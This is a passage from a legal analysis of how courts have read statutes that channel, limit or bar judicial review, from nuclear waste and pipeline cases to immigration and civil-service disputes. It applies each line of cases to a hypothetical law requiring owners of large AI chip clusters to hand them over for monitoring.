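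Bryson's answer on the APA matters more for chips. The APA allows general suits against agencies only where a plaintiff has "no other adequate remedy in a court", and Allegra thought the contract suit was adequate. Bryson held that this limit does not apply when Congress has written a specific review clause. Without such a clause, the government could argue that compensation is an adequate remedy for a chip owner and that no court should examine the order itself, but that argument should fail if Congress has written one.

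Judge Arthur Gajarsa dissented, writing that the "unavoidable delays" clause dealt only with liability for damages, and that the D.C. Circuit had therefore forbidden the government to defend itself in another court's contract case. That is a serious objection, because it is hard to describe such an order as having nothing to do with money. The majority answered that the department could not promise to meet a date and then use the contract's terms to make the promise conditional. I think the majority better understood what Congress wanted, though it left the division of authority between the two courts unclear.

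The utility had sued in 2001, and nine years later the trial court had still not ruled on its claim. By the time of the 2010 ruling, dozens of similar suits had produced more than $1 billion in judgments, according to Courthouse News. In 2013 the government again pleaded unavoidable delay, and Chief Judge Rader (2013) rejected what he called the latest in a line of such attempts. None of these suits stopped work on a burial site.

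### Yucca Mountain

Petitions against the site itself tested how fast the courts of appeals could decide cases. In 1987 Congress told the Energy Department to study only Yucca Mountain, about 100 miles from Las Vegas. In 2002 the President recommended the site, Nevada objected as the Act allowed, and Congress overrode the objection, with the Senate voting on 9 July.

The ruling came exactly two years later, in the D.C. Circuit's *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004). The court had combined thirteen petitions against EPA, the NRC and the Energy Department. EPA had issued its radiation limits in June 2001, so the first challengers waited three years, partly because the court heard their case with challenges to later decisions. Section 119 does not mention EPA, and the judges had to decide whether they had jurisdiction over its rule before they reached the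 merits. A chip clause would need to name every agency involved in the programme.

Nevada lost its constitutional claim because Congress may decide how to use federal land. Most of its complaints about how officials had chosen the site were moot by then. As with the Alaska pipeline, Congress's approval had removed most of the legal risk. But the court struck down EPA's 10,000-year limit on how long the site had to contain radiation, because Congress had told EPA to follow the National Academy of Sciences, whose advice pointed to a longer period. The nuclear industry's lobby decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Yucca standard won't be appealed* (2004), and EPA did not publish a replacement limit until 2008.

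The Energy Department applied for a licence that June. The Act gave the NRC three years to decide, with a possible fourth, but the Obama administration opposed the site and the NRC shut down its review. South Carolina, Washington State and others asked the D.C. Circuit to intervene. The court dismissed their first case as too early in July 2011. It ruled on the second, *In re Aiken County*, in August 2013, ordering the NRC by two votes to one to resume work with the $11 million it had left. Judge Merrick Garland objected that the agency could do little more with that money than unpack its boxes and pack them up again. NRC staff finished their safety report in January 2015, but Congress provided no more money and the NRC never decided on the licence.

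If a chip statute also let people sue over a failure to act, a company that had given up its chips could ask a court to make the Commerce Department collect a competitor's. The court could order officials to continue collecting chips, but it could not pay for secure buildings or inspectors.

### Who may file a petition

While the Yucca Mountain project was stalled, private companies proposed temporary storage sites. The NRC licensed one in West Texas in September 2021. Challenges to such licences come under the Hobbs Act, the statute at issue in the junk-fax cases, which lets only a "party aggrieved" petition. Section 119 has no such wording, which helps explain why Nevada, Las Vegas and several environmental groups could all petition over Yucca Mountain.

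Texas had sent the NRC comments on the site but had not joined the licensing case. Fasken, a local oil and ranching company, had asked to join, but the NRC refused and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal. Both sued in the Fifth Circuit, which cancelled the licence in 2023. It reasoned that even a non-party could bring an ultra vires claim, meaning a claim that the agency had exceeded its legal authority.

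In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. It held that only the licence applicant, or someone the NRC had admitted to the proceeding, was a party. The Court also kept ultra vires claims as narrow as they are under the export-control law, and held that Texas and Fasken had presented an ordinary argument about the NRC's authority as an ultra vires claim. Such claims are also unavailable to people who already have an adequate route to court, and Fasken had been able to appeal the NRC's refusal to admit it. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, thought that Texas and Fasken had both done enough to count as parties. The Court did not decide whether the NRC could license such a site, which the NRC had done three years and nine months earlier.

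A chip owner who received an order by name could easily show that it was a party. A bank that lent money against the servers, or a customer whose work ran on them, might not be a party. If the department issued orders without any hearing, judges might struggle to identify a proceeding that anyone had been a party to. Congress could avoid the problem by listing who may petition.

The ultra vires ruling also helps a government that gives owners a fair hearing, because an owner's ultra vires claim in a district court would probably fail if the owner could take its objections to a named court of appeals within a reasonable time.

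### Where a chip owner would claim money

A chip clause could avoid most of the litigation seen under the waste act by covering every rule, order and failure to act under the chip statute, as well as challenges to the statute itself. It could also state that claims for compensation stay in the Court of Federal Claims, and that the reviewing court's decision on whether an order was lawful binds both sides there. Compensation claims do not delay the transfer of chips, so the government would lose little time by allowing them.

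Timing would still be a problem because a rule dating from 1868 bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a claim if the plaintiff already has a suit pending elsewhere against the United States over substantially the same facts. The Supreme Court applied the rule strictly in *United States v. Tohono O'odham Nation* (2011). If an owner petitioned against an order and sued for compensation a week later, the compensation suit would probably be dismissed, and the owner would have to refile after the petition ended. The usual six-year limit on such claims should leave time for that, but a small company might need the money sooner. Congress could exempt chip cases from the rule.

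An owner that won its petition would get its servers back but might not be paid for the months without them because, as with the railroads, owners have a right to compensation only if the taking was authorised. The statute would have to provide for that loss separately.

The waste contracts also show a risk for owners who kept remote use of their consolidated chips, since they would depend on the government for that access for years. If the monitored facilities opened late or ran badly, these owners would be in much the same position as the power companies. The D.C. Circuit would not order the Energy Department to collect the waste, and a court might likewise refuse to order the government to provide computing time, leaving chip owners to sue for money.

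## 1986 to 2026: how judges read limits on review narrowly

The gaps in the nuclear waste law came from careless drafting. Judges have also narrowed clauses that Congress wrote with more care, usually because they doubted that Congress meant to leave people without any court. Doctors, farm workers, accountants and prisoners have all kept cases in courts that a statute seemed to close to them. A chip owner would cite those cases, but the government would have good answers to most of the arguments.

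### Clear words for closing the courts

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, had a regulation that let insurers pay family doctors different amounts for similar services. A Michigan doctors' association challenged it. The government replied that two provisions of the Medicare law barred any review of payment questions, according to Quimbee's *Bowen v. Michigan Academy of Family Physicians*. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *Bowen v. Mich. Academy of Family Physicians* (1986). It presumed that Congress wants judges to check whether agencies obey the law, and required strong evidence to conclude otherwise. It found that Congress had barred challenges to the amount of a particular payment but not to the regulation behind it. By the same reasoning, if a clause barred review of the Commerce Department's chip counts, owners could still challenge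 its counting rules.

The Supreme Court requires even clearer language before it reads a law as barring constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), which plaintiffs can cite against the export-control bureau, the CIA had dismissed a covert technician after he told the agency that he was gay. The National Security Act let the Director dismiss any employee when he thought it advisable in the national interest. Chief Justice William Rehnquist found nothing in the Act that clearly ruled out constitutional claims. He read it narrowly to avoid the serious constitutional question that would arise if a law closed every court to such claims. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting in part, had no doubt that Congress could keep claims against the CIA out of the lower courts. The Supreme Court has still not settled how far Congress may go in barring constitutional claims.

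These rulings help an owner much less when the statute sends its case to another court than when it bars review in every court. In *Shalala v. Illinois Council on Long Term Care, Inc* (2000), an association of nursing homes sued in a district court over Medicare regulations that punish substandard homes. The Medicare law forbids ordinary suits over claims arising under it, and makes a home take its case through the agency before going to court. The Supreme Court enforced that rule by five votes to four. Justice Stephen Breyer's majority opinion confined the doctors' case to situations in which having to go through the agency would mean no review at all. He accepted that the delay would hurt some homes, but wrote that Congress had chosen to accept that harm in order to run a huge programme. Scalia (2000), one of the dissenters, doubted that the Court had decided the doctors' case correctly.

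### Suing over the whole procedure

The Immigration Reform and Control Act of 1986 offered legal status to people who had worked on American farms without permission. Courts could review a denial only as part of a challenge to a deportation order. The Haitian Refugee Center and a group of applicants sued in a district court over how officials ran the interviews. They alleged that officials concealed unfavourable evidence, provided no competent interpreters for Haitians and kept no word-for-word record.

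The Justice Department's brief to the Supreme Court, *McNary v. Haitian Refugee Center, Inc* (1990), argued that the Act ruled out general suits over a "pattern and practice" and that review at the deportation stage was enough. The Court disagreed in 1991, seven to two. The Act limited review "of a determination respecting an application", and the majority took "a determination" to mean a single decision. Judges reviewing a denial also had to work from the administrative record, and one applicant's file would contain little evidence of how officials treated everyone. Most applicants could have reached a court only by surrendering for deportation.

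Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the opinion, pointed out that Congress could have used broader language, for example by referring to all questions of law and fact. Two years later, in a case about another amnesty under the same Act, the Court added a second limit, under which applicants generally could not challenge a regulation until officials had applied it to them.

If a chip statute sent only "review of a chip consolidation order" to a court of appeals, a trade association could still sue in a district court over the department's method. It could argue, for example, that inspectors never let owners see the network evidence used to treat two sites as one cluster. If the clause covered every claim arising from the programme, that suit would probably fail. The association would also lack one of the farm workers' best arguments, because chip owners can petition a court of appeals without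 risking deportation. It would regain part of that argument if the statute made owners hand over their chips before filing.

### Routes that Congress only implied

Some statutes provide for review of agency decisions in a court of appeals without saying that this is the only option, so judges must decide whether anyone may sue elsewhere. The leading case began at a non-union coal mine in Wyoming, where workers chose two employees of the miners' union as their safety representatives. The company sued in a district court to avoid recognising them. In *Thunder Basin Coal Co. v. Reich* (1994), the Supreme Court held that the company had to use the process in the mine safety law, which went through a review commission and then a court of appeals. The company objected that it would have to obey or risk daily fines. The Court answered that no fine would be due until the commission and the court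 of appeals had ruled.

In *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, Furman (2026) set out the test that judges have drawn from this case. They first ask whether the statute's text, structure and purpose make it "fairly discernible" that Congress meant to shut out the district courts. If so, they ask whether Congress meant the special route to cover this kind of claim. To decide that, they consider whether the route could leave the plaintiff without meaningful review, whether the claim is "wholly collateral" to the review provisions, and whether it falls outside the agency's expertise.

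The results have depended on what the plaintiff challenged. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), a small Nevada accounting firm argued that the board supervising auditors was unconstitutional because the President had too little power over its members. The special route covered only the board's rules and sanctions, so the firm would have had to be punished before it could make that argument. The Supreme Court let the firm sue in district court instead.

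The Internal Revenue Service dismissed Michael Elgin because he had failed to register for the military draft, and he argued that a law imposing this penalty only on men was unconstitutional. In *Elgin v. Department of the Treasury* (2012), the Court held, six to three, that he had to take his claim to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, and then to the Federal Circuit. The board had said that it could not strike down a statute, but the Federal Circuit could. The majority also held that *Webster*'s requirement of clear words does not apply when Congress merely sends constitutional claims to a particular court.

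In *Axon Enterprise v. Federal Trade Commission* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously agreed that two parties fighting federal agencies could sue in district court. Axon, which makes Tasers and police cameras, was fighting the commission over a merger, and Michelle Cochran, an accountant, was fighting the Securities and Exchange Commission. Both argued that the agencies' in-house judges were unconstitutionally protected from dismissal. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that going through an unlawful proceeding was itself the injury, and that an appeal at the end could not undo it.

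| What judges ask | Elgin | Axon and Cochran | A chip owner who calls the statute unconstitutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the special route leave no meaningful review? | No: the Federal Circuit could decide his claim | Yes: the proceeding would be over by the time of an appeal | Probably not, if a court can rule before officials destroy the chips |
| Is the claim separate from what the route reviews? | No: he wanted his job back | Yes: they contested the agencies' power to try them at all | Probably not: the owner wants the order cancelled |
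| Is it outside the agency's expertise? | No: the board could settle employment questions that might end the case | Yes: the agencies had no special knowledge of the separation of powers | Partly: the department could still find the cluster too small, which would end the case |

So the owner looks more like Elgin than like Axon. It might do better if it challenged the decision-maker's authority. If Congress let the coalition's technical body make binding rulings on American clusters, an owner summoned to a long hearing could argue that the Constitution gives an international body no such power, and that the hearing itself was already harming the owner. If officials issued orders without a hearing, the owner would have no unlawful proceeding to challenge. Its only harm would be the loss of its chips, which a court of appeals could prevent.

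The test itself may change. Justice Neil Gorsuch would have dropped it in *Axon*, because the general statute giving district courts power over federal questions has no exception for routes of review that judges infer. In a Supreme Court brief, NTEU (2026), a union of federal employees, asked the justices to eliminate or modify the test in a case where the Eleventh Circuit had applied it to a claim that a law was unconstitutional on its face.

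A chip clause that expressly named one court for all claims, including attacks on the statute, would remove most of the arguments in this line of cases. In *Axon*, Kagan assumed that Congress may displace the district courts by saying so, and the Supreme Court has usually enforced such statements. It did so for price control in *Lockerty* and *Yakus*, for EPA's decisions in *Harrison* and for the nursing homes in 2000. In most of the exceptions, the statute's words did not cover the claim, as in *McNary* and, for enforcement suits, *McLaughlin*.

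### The floor under habeas corpus

*Boumediene v. Bush* (2008) is the main modern case in which the Supreme Court found an explicit and exclusive procedure constitutionally inadequate. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government held foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba, and military tribunals decided whether each was an "enemy combatant". In 2005 Congress made the D.C. Circuit the only court that could review those decisions. The next year it barred the prisoners from seeking habeas corpus, the procedure in which a judge examines whether a detention is lawful.

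The Constitution allows Congress to suspend habeas corpus only in cases of rebellion or invasion. Congress had not claimed to be suspending it, so the bar could stand only if the D.C. Circuit's review was an adequate substitute for habeas. The Court held, by five votes to four, that it was not. The D.C. Circuit could check whether a tribunal had followed the Defense Department's procedures and whether those procedures were lawful. But a prisoner could not give the court evidence discovered after his tribunal had finished, even though he had faced the tribunal without a lawyer and without seeing much of the evidence against him. Some of the men had been in custody for six years. That November, a district judge examined the evidence against Lakhdar Boumediene and ordered his release.

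Property owners have no equivalent of the habeas guarantee and must rely on the Fifth Amendment, which is more flexible. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), judges deciding how much procedure is due weigh what the owner could lose, how likely officials are to make a mistake without further safeguards, and the burden those safeguards would put on the government. Inspectors can count servers more reliably than a tribunal can judge a detainee's loyalties, and an owner can recover sealed servers or be paid for them. A court would therefore probably accept less procedure for chip owners than for detainees. The part of *Boumediene* most useful to an owner is its objection to a closed record. If the department issued an order without hearing from the owner, and the reviewing court could look only at the department's file, nobody independent would examine the owner's evidence that one of the buildings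 belonged to somebody else.

The majority did not object to using a single court. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that channeling future cases to one district court would reduce the burden on the government, and he called this a legitimate aim. A government lawyer defending a chip clause could quote him.

### Missed deadlines

Some deadlines are jurisdictional, meaning that a court has no power to hear a case filed late. The judge must dismiss it even if the government does not object and the delay was nobody's fault. Since the 2000s the Supreme Court has treated a deadline as jurisdictional only if Congress clearly made it so. For other deadlines, judges presume that they may pause the deadline for reasons of fairness (equitable tolling) unless the statute indicates otherwise.

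In *Boechler v. Commissioner* (2022), a North Dakota law firm had 30 days to contest a tax collection decision and filed one day late. The sentence setting the deadline also mentioned the Tax Court's jurisdiction in a parenthesis. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for a unanimous Court, found that link too unclear to make the deadline jurisdictional and held that the firm could ask for tolling.

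Stuart Harrow, a Defense Department employee, lost six days' pay in a 2013 furlough and appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board. For more than five years the board had too few members to decide cases. When it finally ruled against him in 2022, it sent the decision to an old email address, and he missed the 60-day limit for going to the Federal Circuit. Under the statute, a petition "must be filed" within that time "notwithstanding any other provision of law". In *Harrow v. Department of Defense* (2024) the Supreme Court unanimously held that even this wording did not make the deadline jurisdictional, though it left the Federal Circuit to decide whether it could excuse the late filing.

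*Riley v. Bondi* (2025) is less favorable to late filers. The government ordered Pierre Riley's deportation to Jamaica in January 2021. He asked for protection from being killed there, and an appeals board turned him down in May 2022. He petitioned a court of appeals within days. The Court held, five to four, that his 30 days had started with the 2021 order and so had run out before the board ruled. It also held that the limit was not jurisdictional. Since the government had also sided with Riley, the court of appeals did not have to dismiss his case.

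A chip statute could produce the problem in *Riley* if the department ordered an owner to hand over a cluster in January and rejected its request for an exemption in June. Drafters could avoid this by starting a new filing period with each decision. *Boechler* and *Harrow* make tolling more plausible for the visual-effects studio that never saw the Federal Register. The D.C. Circuit has long treated the Clean Air Act's 60-day filing deadline as jurisdictional, and challengers now have grounds to ask it to reconsider. But even a court with the power to excuse a late filing doesn't have to use it, and judges seldom accept ignorance of a published rule as an extraordinary circumstance.

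Congress can also rule out tolling by writing that no court has jurisdiction over a late petition. The six-year limit on suits in the Court of Federal Claims is jurisdictional even without such wording, because the Supreme Court followed its own nineteenth-century precedents in *John R. Sand & Gravel Co. v. United States* (2008). A chip owner who filed a compensation claim late therefore could not get tolling.

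### When the reviewing body stops working

Harrow's five-year wait raises the question of whether people may go to an ordinary court when a statute sends them to a body that cannot act. This question is harder than the one about his missed deadline, and courts have come closest to answering it in the civil service disputes of 2025 and 2026.

Immigration judges are Justice Department employees, and since 2017 the department has restricted what they may say in public about their work. Their association sued in a Virginia district court in 2020. The district judge dismissed the case in 2023 because the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, the law in Elgin's case, sends such complaints to the Special Counsel, who investigates them, and to the Merit Systems Protection Board. President Trump then removed the Special Counsel and two board members. The law professor Vladeck writes in *Bonus 230*, an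 issue of his Supreme Court newsletter, that the board lacked a quorum for much of 2025.

In June 2025 the Fourth Circuit agreed that the claims would normally belong in the agency channel. But it thought Congress had made the channel exclusive on the assumption that its members were independent and able to work, and it told the district court to find out whether that was still true. That November, nine of the Fourth Circuit's judges voted against rehearing the case (*National Association of Immigration Judges v. Owen*, 2025). In a brief to the Supreme Court, NAIJ (2026), the immigration judges' association, defended the ruling by stressing that courts had only inferred the channel's exclusivity from how Congress designed it, an inference that might no longer hold if the design had collapsed.

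The Supreme Court reversed on 26 May 2026 in *Margolin v. National Association of Immigration Judges* (*Order List*, 2026). In an unsigned opinion, the justices reversed on procedural grounds, because nobody had raised the broken-channel argument and judges should decide the case the parties bring. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Barrett, would also have rejected the argument on the merits. He wrote that statutes change "only when Congress changes them", whatever the President has done to the people who administer them. Vladeck called Barrett's vote an ominous sign for a range of channelling disputes, because she so often casts the deciding vote.

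The Court has therefore not ruled on whether a review channel that no longer works still binds, though two justices have said that it does. Lower courts had earlier required employees to go to a board even when it lacked a quorum. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, pointed out that those courts required an employee to show that an agency appeal would certainly fail. Under *Thunder Basin*, the employee need only show that the channel could foreclose meaningful review, which is probably easier.

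After the reversal, the Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal in August. The association returned to the Supreme Court on 17 November, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Immigration Judges Return to Supreme Court, Seeking Right to Challenge Gag Order*. It now argues that the channel may provide no review even when all the posts are filled, because this kind of complaint reaches the board only if the Special Counsel agrees to take it there. *Immigration judges make First Amendment appeal to Supreme Court* (Gooding, 2026) reports that, by the petition's count, this process produced one appeal between fiscal years 2020 and 2025.

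Other employees have argued that the channel never covered them. The Justice Department fired Maurene Comey, a New York prosecutor, in July 2025, citing only Article II of the Constitution, which gives the President executive power. The 1978 law lets employees appeal actions "taken under" its provisions, and Judge Furman held in April 2026 that a firing under Article II was not one of them. Bednar (2026), in *Maurene Comey’s Firing Exposes the Limits of Thunder Basin*, noted that the government had earlier told the board much the same thing. Bednar, who had helped with a brief supporting Comey's position, also noted that an agency could easily defeat the argument by citing the statute in the dismissal letter.

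By late October the same judge had ruled such firings unlawful (Wagner 2026, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). Two immigration judges fired in February 2025 took the official route instead. The board ruled against them in March 2026, holding that Congress could not restrict the President's power to remove them. The full Federal Circuit agreed that autumn to hear the case (CBS News, *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*). The official route does lead to a court, but the two judges took more than a year and a half to reach a hearing there.

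On 10 November the D.C. Circuit ruled in a case involving another emptied board. The President had removed six of the seven members of the board that must by law approve any dismissal of the director of Voice of America, the government-funded broadcaster. The administration tried to dismiss the director without that approval. The court held that the dispute did not belong in the civil service channel and that the approval was still required, according to *You're Fired! Not So Fast, Says DC Circuit in Voice of America* (2026), a report on the conservative site RedState. The result fits Thomas's view that a statute still applies when the body it relies on is empty, though here the rule bound the government.

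Under Thomas's view, chip owners could be stuck with consolidation orders if a statute made them appeal first to a new review board in the Commerce Department and the President left the board without a quorum. The orders would stay in force while the appeals waited. Congress could lower that risk by sending petitions directly to an existing court of appeals, whose judges the President cannot remove. If it wanted a board anyway, it could count an appeal as denied when the board misses a deadline, as the 1944 price-control amendments did, so that the owner could go to court.

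## 1996 to 2023: laws that forbid injunctions or end pending suits

An owner could file on time in a working court and still lose its chips if the judges had no power to suspend the order while they considered the case. Congress can take that power away, as it did for wartime price ceilings, but only in clear language. Since 1996 it has put several such limits into immigration and border laws. In 2023 it went further and ended pending lawsuits over a gas pipeline.

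### When the statute does not mention stays

In October 1939 the FCC, without holding a hearing, let a radio station in Columbus, Ohio, move to the frequency that a Cincinnati station was using. Scripps-Howard Radio, which ran the Cincinnati station, appealed to the D.C. Circuit and asked it to suspend the decision during the appeal. The section of the Communications Act that allowed the appeal did not mention stays. The FCC had accepted such stays for years, but it now argued that the court could not grant one. The court's six judges split evenly and passed the question to the Supreme Court.

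In *Scripps-Howard Radio, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1942), the Supreme Court held six to two that an appeals court could suspend a commission order during an appeal, even though the section of the Communications Act governing the appeal didn't mention stays. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote for the majority that judges had always had this power, and that review would be "an idle ceremony" if the situation changed for good before a court could correct the mistake. The majority would not assume that Congress had removed the power unless Congress clearly said so. Justices William Douglas and Frank Murphy dissented because another section of the Act did provide for stays, which they took as a sign that Congress had left them out of this one on purpose.

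In January 1942, Congress passed the Emergency Price Control Act, which explicitly barred courts from suspending price orders while they heard challenges. A chip statute that named one court and a deadline but didn't mention interim relief would, like the Communications Act, leave judges free to suspend orders.

### When a limit on injunctions does not cover stays

The Illegal Immigration Reform and Immigrant Responsibility Act of 1996 changed how courts review deportation orders. Before the act, a person who challenged an order could stay in the country until the court ruled, but leaving ended the case. Congress ended the automatic stay and let people continue their cases from abroad. It also barred courts from acting to "enjoin" a deportation unless the person showed, by clear and convincing evidence, that the law prohibited it.

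Jean Marc Nken, who came from Cameroon and feared persecution there, asked the Fourth Circuit to suspend his deportation, and the court refused without comment. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the Supreme Court held 7–2 that the strict test did not apply to him. An injunction orders someone to do or stop doing something, whereas a stay temporarily removes the legal force of the order under review. Congress had used "stay" elsewhere in the same part of the Act but not in this limit. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, thought that a court order stopping officials from deporting someone was effectively an injunction.

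Owners who petition a court of appeals against a chip consolidation order would be asking for a stay. If Congress barred only injunctions, they would have a good argument under *Nken* that the ban did not apply. Drafters who wanted a complete ban would have to forbid any court to stay, enjoin or otherwise delay an order.

Nken still had to meet the ordinary test for a stay, which resembles the one in *Winter*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that deportation alone is not irreparable harm, because a person who wins from abroad can return. He relied on the government's account of how it brought such people back. In 2012 the government admitted to the Court that this account had been too favourable. A judge who refused to pause a chip order because officials promised to return the servers would be relying on a similar assurance, and might reasonably ask first how the officials would store them.

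### A ban on relief for groups

Another clause of the 1996 Act says that no court except the Supreme Court may "enjoin or restrain the operation of" certain immigration provisions, except in an individual's case. Esteban Aleman Gonzalez and other immigrants who had spent months in detention while they fought deportation sued on behalf of everyone in the same position. Two district courts ordered the government to give whole classes of detainees bail hearings.

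In *Garland v. Aleman Gonzalez* (2022), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the judges had lacked the power to do that. The detainees argued that an order making officials follow a law does not restrain the law's operation. Justice Alito answered that people often speak of the "improper" operation of something, so the clause also applies when officials are carrying out a law wrongly. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that many detainees would lose any real chance to protect their rights. As SCOTUSblog noted, the ruling did not bar injunctions for individuals. Two weeks later, in *Biden v. Texas*, the Court added that the clause limits what a judge may order but does not stop the judge from deciding whether a policy is lawful.

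After *Trump v. CASA*, class actions became the main way for owners to win an injunction that protects more than the people who sued. A chip clause with the 1996 wording would rule out class-wide injunctions too. Each owner would then need its own injunction, and even if it won one, the rest of the consolidation would continue.

### The border barrier waiver

The 1996 Act also told the government to build barriers along the Mexican border, and let it set aside two environmental laws to do so. In 2005 Congress widened this power, letting the Homeland Security Secretary waive "all legal requirements" that he thinks he must set aside to build quickly. People can challenge a waiver only in a federal district court, only on constitutional grounds and only within 60 days. The loser can appeal only by asking the Supreme Court to hear the case. The clause doesn't forbid preliminary injunctions.

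The first test concerned a river conservation area in Arizona. On 10 October 2007 Judge Ellen Huvelle, in Washington, temporarily stopped construction there because she doubted that the government had properly studied the construction's effects. Sixteen days later the Secretary, Michael Chertoff, waived the environmental laws behind the suit, along with many others. The challengers then argued that Congress had given him too much power to cancel laws. Huvelle rejected that argument on 18 December, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case the following June.

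| Where the challengers objected | Waiver | Trial judge rejected the challenge | Supreme Court refused the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | October 2007 | December 2007 | June 2008 |
| Texas | April 2008 | August 2008 | June 2009 |
| California | August and September 2017 | February 2018 | December 2018 |
| New Mexico | January 2018 | September 2019 | June 2020 |

The government won these four disputes in the trial court within about two to twenty months of the waiver. It probably succeeded mostly because the law permitted only a few kinds of claim, so officials no longer had to defend an environmental study. The limit on appeals did not cover every claim, however. In the California dispute, the challengers argued that the 1996 Act did not authorise those barriers at all. The Ninth Circuit held in 2019 that this claim did not arise from the waiver, so it heard the appeal even though Congress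 had provided only for certiorari. It then ruled for the government.

In 2026 a new dispute reached the Supreme Court, over waivers for barriers and roads in the Big Bend area of west Texas. The challengers were a river guide, an environmental nonprofit and a group that looks after a historic church. On 2 October Judge Kathleen Cardone, in El Paso, stopped work along a 517-mile stretch of the border. Congress had authorised barriers in areas of "high illegal entry", and she pointed out that Big Bend had the lowest rate on the border, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court OKs border wall construction in Big Bend area of Texas* (2026).

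Because Cardone could hear only constitutional claims, the challengers had to present their objection as one. They relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress for certain very significant actions. Cardone agreed that this was a constitutional claim. On 9 November, 38 days after her order, the Supreme Court suspended it. The justices wrote that no "constitutional" major-questions claim exists and that the government was "exceedingly likely to prevail" on jurisdiction, according to Fox 26 Houston's *Supreme Court allows Big Bend border wall construction to proceed, pauses injunction*. Officials had said the delay was costing nearly $500,000 a day.

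The challengers argued that nobody could restore the canyons once crews had bulldozed them. The Court answered that Congress, by allowing the waivers, had already put quick construction ahead of preventing that kind of harm. Only Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, without giving reasons. As a trial judge in 2019, she had rejected the New Mexico challenge. Vladeck, in *Congress Should Press Pause on BAAJA*, thought that the government was right about the law but that the balance of harms did not justify stepping in so early.

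A lawyer for chip owners would easily distinguish the case because its challengers, like those who opposed the Alaska oil pipeline, relied on protections that Congress had created and could waive. The border law also allows constitutional claims.

### The Mountain Valley Pipeline

The Mountain Valley Pipeline carries natural gas 303 miles from West Virginia to southern Virginia. Federal regulators approved it in 2017, but the Fourth Circuit kept cancelling other permits the pipeline needed. The court threw out permission to cross the Jefferson National Forest in July 2018 and again in January 2022, as the U.S. government (2023) told the Supreme Court. The Congressional Research Service's *Mountain Valley Pipeline Litigation Tests Congress’s Power to Limit Federal Court Jurisdiction* reports that the same three judges decided most of the cases, which the company suggested could look unfair.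 Officials issued the approvals again in 2023, and environmental groups challenged them in the Fourth Circuit again.

Congress stepped in with the Fiscal Responsibility Act, which it had to pass to keep the government from defaulting on its debts. President Biden signed it on 3 June 2023. Senator Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia blamed the Fourth Circuit's rulings for the unfinished pipeline and called the situation a "judicial hellhole", a remark that the Southern Environmental Law Center (2023) quoted against the law in court. Section 324 had four main effects:

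- Congress approved every federal authorisation needed to build the pipeline and start running it, whatever other laws required.
- The Army Corps of Engineers had 21 days to issue the permits still outstanding.
- No court could review the approvals any longer, even in a suit already under way.
- Only the D.C. Circuit could hear a claim that section 324 itself was invalid, or that officials had gone beyond it.

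The government and the company asked the Fourth Circuit to dismiss the petitions. Instead, on 10 and 11 July, the court suspended two of the approvals without explaining why, and work stopped again. The company asked the Supreme Court to lift both stays, and it did so on 27 July, also without giving reasons. No justice recorded a dissent.

That same day the Fourth Circuit heard argument on whether to dismiss the challenge. It dismissed the challenge on 11 August, 69 days after the law took effect, because section 324 had removed its jurisdiction. One judge called the section "a blueprint for the construction of a natural gas pipeline by legislative fiat", according to Law360's *4th Circuit Dismisses Pipeline Challenge, Bemoaning Power Of ‘Legislative Fiat’* (2023). The pipeline began carrying gas in June 2024.

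The July stays held for about two and a half weeks, although Congress had told every court that it could not review the approvals. Judges can do this because a court may decide whether it has jurisdiction, and the Supreme Court accepted in a 1947 coal strike case that a judge may keep matters as they are while deciding. The justices did not explain their July order, so it is unclear whether they thought the Fourth Circuit lacked the power to grant the stays or had misused it. Even if a chip statute had the strictest ban on interim relief, judges could still pause enforcement for a few weeks while they worked out whether the ban was valid, and the draft agreement's staged schedule requires clusters of more than 1,000 H100s to be under monitoring by day 10.

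### Whether Congress may decide a case by ending it

The pipeline's opponents argued that Congress had done the judges' job by picking the winner of a particular lawsuit. The argument comes from a Civil War property case, *United States v. Klein* (1871). Federal agents had seized and sold cotton belonging to a Mississippi man who later accepted a presidential pardon. A wartime law let loyal owners recover the money, and the man's estate won $125,300 in the Court of Claims. While the government's appeal was pending, Congress passed a law that treated the pardon as proof of disloyalty and ordered courts to dismiss such claims. The Supreme Court refused to apply the law. It held that Congress could limit the Court's jurisdiction but could not use that power to dictate how judges decided a pending case. It also held that the law interfered with the President's power to pardon by taking away a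 pardon's effect.

Congress may, however, change the law that applies to a pending case. In *Bank Markazi v. Peterson* (2016), the Court upheld a statute that let victims of terrorism collect money from Iran's central bank in one lawsuit, identified by docket number. Congress had written a new rule and left the judges to apply it. According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), the decision seemed to reduce *Klein*'s importance.

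Two years later the justices could not agree on where the limit lay. David Patchak, who lived near a planned casino in Michigan, sued over the government's decision to hold the land in trust for a Native American tribe. The Supreme Court let his suit go ahead in 2012. In 2014 Congress ordered that any suit about that land "shall be promptly dismissed", and Patchak's was the only one, according to Ballotpedia's *Patchak v. Zinke*. The Court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three in 2018, with no majority for any reason:

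- Justice Thomas, with Justices Stephen Breyer, Samuel Alito and Elena Kagan, held that Congress had changed the law by removing jurisdiction, which it may do even when the change decides a pending case.
- Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor voted the same way because people can sue the government only with its consent, and Congress had withdrawn that consent.
- Chief Justice Roberts, with Justices Anthony Kennedy and Neil Gorsuch, dissented. He thought Congress had decided Patchak's case itself, a power the Constitution gives only to courts.

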